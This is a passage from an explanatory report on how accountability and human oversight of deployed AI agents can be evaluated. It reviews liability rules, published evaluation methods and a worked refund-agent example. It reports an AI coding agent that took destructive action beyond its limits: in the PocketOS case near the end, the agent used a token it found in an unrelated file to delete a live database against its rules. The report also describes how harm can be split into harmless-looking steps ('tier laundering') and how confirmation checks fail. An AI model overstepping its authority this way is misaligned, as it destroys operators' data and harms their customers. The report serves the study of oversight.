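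The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defect even if they were not careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Courts judging whether a product was defective must consider its ability to learn after release. A manufacturer generally cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if the cause was an update or something else within its control. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

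The directive would not help the customer who received €90 too little. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so she would have to rely on her contract and consumer law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove in other claims. National rules therefore still govern many of the errors that office and shopping agents make.

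### Who answers, and how much oversight is enough

| Rules | Legal force | Who answers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider for design, deployer for use | How many errors an overseer must catch |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | The organisation and suppliers, as they agree | Which actions are serious enough for a checkpoint |
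| UK consumer law | Binding, with guidance from the CMA | The business using the agent | How often to check decisions, and how many |
| UK financial rules | Binding | The regulated firm and its senior managers | Which controls suit a given level of autonomy |
| FSB guidance | Not binding | The firm, with oversight by its board | Where to set the approval triggers |
| California's AB 316 | Binding | Developers, modifiers and users, if another rule makes them liable | What counts as reasonable care |
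| EU Product Liability Directive | Binding through national law | Mainly the manufacturer | How safe an agent that keeps changing must be |

Most of these rules make it fairly easy to hold an organisation responsible, provided the claimant can identify it. They are less clear about how suppliers and deployers should split the cost, which often depends on contracts that customers never see.

They are much vaguer about how much oversight is enough. If the shop's manager checks 120 of 600 refunds a day, nothing in the table shows whether that 20% is sufficient. There is good reason not to set a fixed quota, which would be excessive for an agent that sends tracking numbers and far too low for one that refuses people credit. A quota might also encourage companies to count reviews without checking whether reviewers catch mistakes.

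But under vague standards, a company can't be sure its arrangements are adequate until a regulator or court judges them, usually after someone has been harmed. Vague standards also favour a shop that hires a reviewer over one that shows he is effective, because outsiders can confirm that he exists much more easily than that he catches errors. Technical standards and regulators' guidance may narrow what is acceptable. Until then, the shop should record why it chose 120 checks, what errors it expected them to catch and what result would make it change the number.

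## How can a deployment be evaluated for accountability?

Most tests of an AI agent measure how many tasks it completes. An evaluation for accountability examines how people oversee the agent and whether they could explain, stop and correct what it does. The shop's refund agent could settle 98% of complaints correctly and still fail such an evaluation if nobody could find out why it got the other 2% wrong. Researchers have published several evaluation methods, but nobody has yet shown that using any of them reduces harms or makes accountability clearer.

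### Published methods and how their authors tested them

Arora and colleagues start the evaluation before anyone builds the agent. In their Agency Justification Record, a team considers six criteria: whether the task's steps are hard to fix in advance, whether it involves unstructured material such as letters, whether it requires action in several systems, whether someone can check progress before harm occurs, whether limits can contain the risk, and whether an agent would beat the existing process by a margin stated beforehand. Their hospital agent, for example, has to reduce discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. They argue that without such a threshold, nobody could show that the decision to use an agent was wrong.

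The sample also needs to be large enough to test the threshold. If 40% of patients now leave late, a 20% reduction would lower the share to 32%, but in a sample of 90, chance alone could move the share by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

The record also lists reasons to reject an agent outright, including outcomes that nobody can verify and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes. The rule about irreversible actions makes more sense if the team applies it only to what the agent may do alone. Taken literally, it would exclude the refund agent, because the agent cannot take back an email.

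A team that goes ahead then writes an Agentic Delegation Policy covering purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance and evolution. The policy sets out the three tiers of authority, what the agent may remember and for how long, which attacks testers should try, and which tests the team must repeat after changing the model. Two experienced practitioners advised on both documents, and Arora and colleagues worked through two examples.

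Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, measure an agent while it works. Let *n* be the number of tasks in the agent's log, *i* the number that the agent created itself, and *a* the number on which it consulted someone. Its autonomy score is

*w* × *i*/*n* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *a*/*n*)

where the weight *w* reflects how much the organisation cares about initiative compared with consultation. Suppose the refund agent handles 600 complaints, creates one subtask for each, such as asking the courier for proof of delivery, and refers 30 cases to the manager. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.975, or about 0.74. If it split each complaint into four subtasks instead, the score would rise to about 0.90, although it would make the same decisions. If the shop raised the limit from €200 to €2,000 and the agent no longer referred any cases,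 the score would rise only to 0.75.

The score is therefore a poor guide to how much authority an agent has. It may be better at detecting drift, because a sudden fall in consultations is a reason to check what changed.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer each try to keep their stock costs down. They varied one firm's autonomy at a time with prompts based on the five user roles from operator to observer. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the results for the other two firms were too noisy to show an effect. The "user" was a function that approved every request, so consulting it could not prevent a mistake. The researchers measured cost and the share of orders filled, neither of which shows whether anyone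 could be held accountable for an order.

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts individual actions into tiers by their stakes and reversibility, so one agent's actions can fall into different tiers. In tier 1, the agent acts and the software logs it. In tier 2, a person is notified at once and can revoke the action. Tier 3 requires approval beforehand, and tier 4 forbids the action or requires several people to authorise it. Its suggested defaults for customer service put looking up an order in tier 1, sending a standard reply in tier 2 and issuing a refund in tier 3. At the shop, these defaults would mean 600 approvals a day, although deployers may adjust the tiers to their own circumstances.

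Bahidika also describes "tier laundering", in which steps that each look harmless add up to a serious act. For example, an agent might read a password file once and then make 25 small uploads. Bahidika proposes software that judges recent actions together, but has not tested it.

Bahidika tested the tiers on 177 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Forty-one cases (23%) fell into tier 4. In 26 of these, the system had medium or high autonomy, and Bahidika concludes that enforcing the framework would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm.

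The data do not support that conclusion. The pilot based its tiers on the system's autonomy and the harm that had already occurred, and put every case of severe harm in tier 4. Someone using the framework beforehand would have to judge the stakes without knowing the outcome. The pilot is also inconsistent about the other 15 severe cases, which Bahidika places in tier 4 when counting incidents but in tier 2 when considering what the framework would have changed. Bahidika acknowledges that a database of incidents cannot show how many harmless actions the tiers would have blocked. Pairs of annotators agreed fairly well, scoring between 0.58 and 0.77 where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but they were rating past harm, which is probably easier than foreseeing it.

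Two other methods concern evidence about individual actions. Shi and DiFranzo follow one action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. An evaluator looks for breaks between the stages. For instance, a shop might have a full log and a helpful complaints desk, but no case number that the desk could use to find the log entry. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists the records needed to reconstruct a decision and illustrates them with a customer service agent that answers emails.

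| Method | What it takes in | What it produces | How its authors tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | A team's answers about the task and the proposed agent | A decision on whether to use an agent, and a written policy | Advice from two practitioners and two worked examples |
| Trumpler and colleagues | A log of tasks and consultations | A score from 0 to 1 | 240 simulated runs |
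| Bahidika | The stakes and reversibility of each action | One of four tiers | 177 past incidents, rated by the harm that occurred |
| Shi and DiFranzo | Evidence about one action | Gaps between permission and a right to challenge | An audit of 63 public documents |
| Cheng and colleagues | Records of an agent's work | An account of a past decision | One illustrative example |

None of these studies compared organisations that used the method with organisations that did not. Research on oversight in general has a similar gap. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of it consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies in which people check artificial tasks. The methods are still useful as lists of what to look for. For example, a shop can find out without a controlled trial which systems its agent's password opens.

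### An evaluation in six steps

The six steps that follow are a synthesis of published work, not an established procedure, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

The evaluator should first list the actions the agent can actually take, based on its tools, passwords and network connections rather than its job description. If it is unclear whether an action is possible, the evaluator should try it in a copy of the system. The list should include anything the agent could do with credentials stored elsewhere on the same computer. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had given its models access to real systems. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) discusses this case alongside incidents at OpenAI and Google.

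The second step is to record who may start each action: a customer, a member of staff, another program or the agent itself. The evaluator can then compare this record with the log. The counts behind Trumpler and colleagues' score are more useful here than the score itself, because they separate tasks the agent created from tasks that came from outside. If 12 of the shop's 600 cases had no complaint attached, the agent would be opening cases without authorisation.

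Third, an evaluator should rate each action's consequence, reversibility and verifiability separately, because an average would hide the one rating that matters most. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for rating agents' actions, also separates the severity of an action's direct harm from the number of people, files or services it touches. For reversibility, it considers both whether someone can restore the data and whether anyone can undo the real-world consequences.

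*Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats reversibility as a declared recovery contract, which depends on the deployment having the promised backups and recovery commands. An evaluator should therefore record who can undo an action, how, and until when. If nobody can provide these details, it is safer to treat the action as irreversible. The paper also warns that an action that can be compensated for later may still do serious harm first, so reversibility and severity need separate ratings.

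The fourth step is to match each class of action to a form of oversight. Nannini and colleagues point out that a later review may not be enough for irreversible actions, such as emailing outsiders or making payments, if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. They also suggest making approval less disruptive by holding only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. While the manager considers a €350 claim, for example, the agent could still ask the courier for its report.

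The presence of a checkpoint is weak evidence that it works. *AURA-Eval* counts an action as having full oversight if it sits behind a mandatory confirmation prompt, but the professional testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands when they saw such a prompt. When reviewers perform that badly, the evaluator should look for a hard limit or a way to reverse the action.

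Fifth, each class of action needs a named person who answers for it. One name for the whole agent may not be enough. In Aquino (2026), *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, the IBM consultant James Cook describes an agent that explains a company's parental leave policy, calculates whether an employee is eligible, suggests a plan and submits the request. If it makes a mistake, responsibility could fall to human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the process. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* argues that the person named also needs a view of what the agent is doing, time to respond and a working stop control.

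Sixth, test the arrangement, and test it again whenever someone changes the model, the tools or the instructions.

### The refund agent, with one mismatch

The table applies the first five steps to the shop.

| Action | Who may start it | Consequence of an error | Can someone undo it? | Can someone check it? | Oversight now | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read complaints and orders | A customer, by complaining | Loss of privacy | Not once a stranger has seen the data | Yes, from access logs | Access only to the rows for that case | Head of customer service |
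| Pay up to €200 | A customer, by complaining | Up to €200 a case and €10,000 a day | Yes, for about €40 in staff time and goodwill | Easily for late parcels, poorly for broken vases | Limits in the payment system, 120 checks a day | Head of customer service |
| Pay more than €200 | The manager | The whole payment | Yes, at a similar cost | Only by investigating | Approval | The manager |
| Refuse or reduce a refund | The agent, after a complaint | The customer loses money the shop owes her | Yes, if someone notices | Usually, against the returns policy | 120 checks a day, customers' complaints | Head of customer service |
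| Promise a sum by email | The agent, after a complaint | The shop may owe whatever the email offers | No | Yes, from the email | None before sending | Nobody |

The last row shows a mismatch, because the shop carefully controls payments but not the promises made by email, perhaps because an email looks less serious than a transfer. The €200 limit applies only in the payment system, so it would not stop an email offering a customer €350 for a damaged table. The customer would then have a good case for holding the shop to the offer.

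To fix this, the shop could let the agent write the email but have ordinary software insert the amount, and only after the payment has passed its checks or the manager has approved it. The software would hold any email containing a different figure until a person had read it. Since the agent could still make an offer in words, such as "we will cover the whole cost", the shop should also restrict offers to a few standard sentences. The head of customer service would be accountable for these sentences and for the software's check on emails.

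Testers could then pose as customers and press the agent for more than €200 in 50 trials. Even if no unauthorised offer got through, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. With 30 large claims a day, that would mean almost two unauthorised offers a day, so the shop would need several hundred trials to be confident that such offers were rare.

### Tests of oversight, and how each can mislead

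Zhu and Cai want evaluations of oversight to measure whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort the work takes, and how well the system recovers. An evaluation that only confirms that an approval button exists does not measure any of these things.

To measure detection, the shop plants cases with known mistakes among those the manager reviews and counts how many he catches. It holds back payments on the planted cases so that no customer is affected. If he catches 7 out of 10, his true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, the shop needs roughly 80 planted cases. It should spread them out, because planting them all in one five-day week would add 16 errors a day to the 2.4 or so he normally meets in 120 checks, and he would learn to expect them. At one each working day, the test would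 take 16 weeks.

The choice of errors strongly affects the result. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the hidden error in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. Their overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. They may have become more careful in general, or merely learned what kind of mistake the study contained.

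A good catch rate also covers only the cases the manager opens, not the other 480 each day.

Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose two managers each review 300 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and each overrides 30, a rate of 10%. The first overrides 27 wrong recommendations and 3 right ones, so 6 final decisions are wrong. The second overrides 3 wrong recommendations and 27 right ones, so 54 are wrong. To tell the managers apart, the shop needs a second person to decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the agent's recommendation or the manager's decision.

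Response times can show that a reviewer neglected a decision, but not that they considered it carefully. A manager who approves 30 large claims in ten minutes cannot have investigated them, but one who takes four minutes over each may have been doing something else. Software that records activity does not solve this problem. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of the time not typing on tasks where they fixed the hidden error, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Typing speed, mouse movement and heart rate did not distinguish the two groups of tasks. A shop that rewarded visible activity might therefore discourage people from pausing to read and think.

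Asking reviewers how thorough they were, rather than how confident they are, is somewhat useful. On average, participants rated the thoroughness of their checks at 4.1 out of 5 on tasks where they found the hidden error and 3.5 where they missed it. These ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, so they cannot be used to tell which of two reviewers is more careful.

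The time needed to stop the agent should include the time before anyone notices a problem. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay €200 on all 25 complaints that arrive in an hour. In an unannounced drill with simulated payments, staff take 40 minutes to notice, 15 to reach someone with access and 5 to halt the agent. By then a real fault would have cost €5,000. A test that began when somebody pressed the stop button would record only five minutes, or about €420. Timing should also continue until the last payment has stopped, because the payment provider may still process transfers the agent requested before the halt.

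To test its records, the shop can pick 20 decisions at random from three months ago, including refusals, and give the files to someone who did not work on them. That person tries to establish what each customer claimed, which version of the policy applied, who had authorised the agent, what it did and whether anyone reviewed the decision. Cheng and colleagues propose that the system keep at least four kinds of record for this purpose: the stages of the agent's work, its actions, its decisions and escalations, and every human intervention.

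The test should include cases that no person saw. In their example, a language model in an email agent judges whether the condition for requesting human approval has been met, and the log records its reason. An evaluator who sampled only emails that a person had approved would miss any that the model wrongly exempted from approval.

A complete file can still be false, so the evaluator should compare it with evidence the agent could not alter, such as the payment provider's statement. Running the model again is not a reliable substitute, because it may produce a different answer to the same complaint and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the agent used. A file can also show clearly how the agent arrived at €90 when the right amount was €180, so the evaluator has to judge the decision separately from the record.

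The shop can test redress by having someone complain that a refund was €20 too low and timing how long it takes for a person to reopen the case. A paid tester will probably persist longer than a customer would, so the result is likely to be too favourable.

These tests measure quality, but a shop also needs to know how much work oversight takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that measured the share of cases people had to review for a system to be 76% reliable. For two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points, the shares were 39.2% and 29.6%. With 600 complaints a day, that would be a difference of about 58 reviews. This share depends on how many errors reviewers catch, so the shop should estimate its own using the results of its planted errors.

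### The PocketOS database deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

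To make the deletion, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in his account. The deletion took nine seconds and apparently also removed the recent backups. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that could not find their bookings.

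In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of access that already existed, including tokens for a single project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. Railway had kept copies elsewhere, but the deletion made them look unavailable on the customer's screen. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact.

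This token could delete anything in the account, which an evaluator could have found by checking what kind of token it was or trying it on a disposable volume. If she had listed actions by the token's purpose, she would have written only "manage web addresses". She would also have had to search the agent's computer for stored credentials, because nobody had given the agent this token for its task.

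Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane says the project's rules and Cursor's own instructions prohibited destructive steps unless a user requested them. But these rules and instructions were text for the model to interpret, and they didn't limit what the token could do.

The reversibility rating would have depended on how the volume was deleted. Railway's dashboard kept a deleted volume for 48 hours, while the older API that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Copies held elsewhere saved the data, but Crane had not known he could rely on them, so before the incident he should have treated the deletion as irreversible.

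Monitoring could not have helped, because nine seconds is too short for a person to notice, understand and stop a deletion. Crane told Aquino that he was watching at his computer when it happened. Crane has since called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, such as requiring a person to type the volume's name. But according to Aquino, the volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, so a person might have typed it and still deleted the wrong volume. The confirmation request would also have to show which environment the volume belonged to and what depended on it.

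Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours and keeps the backups available during that time, so customers can reverse a mistake if they notice it in time. The delay does not reduce what an overly powerful token can do. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented this deletion, whatever the agent had concluded about the mismatch.

The rental firms were PocketOS's customers, so PocketOS owed them an explanation. Crane gave one, and spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Railway was well placed to answer for the token's unclear permissions and the immediate deletion, and Cursor for the safeguards that failed. But PocketOS had stored the token where its agent could find it. Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which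 it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. A model wrote this afterwards in response to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The token's permissions and the recorded command are better evidence, and they show faults that people could fix.

A recovery drill would probably have been the most useful test. If PocketOS had tried to restore its database in March without using the original volume, it would have discovered how old its only usable backup was. The drill should also have included contacting Railway. Crane posted a public message to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data.
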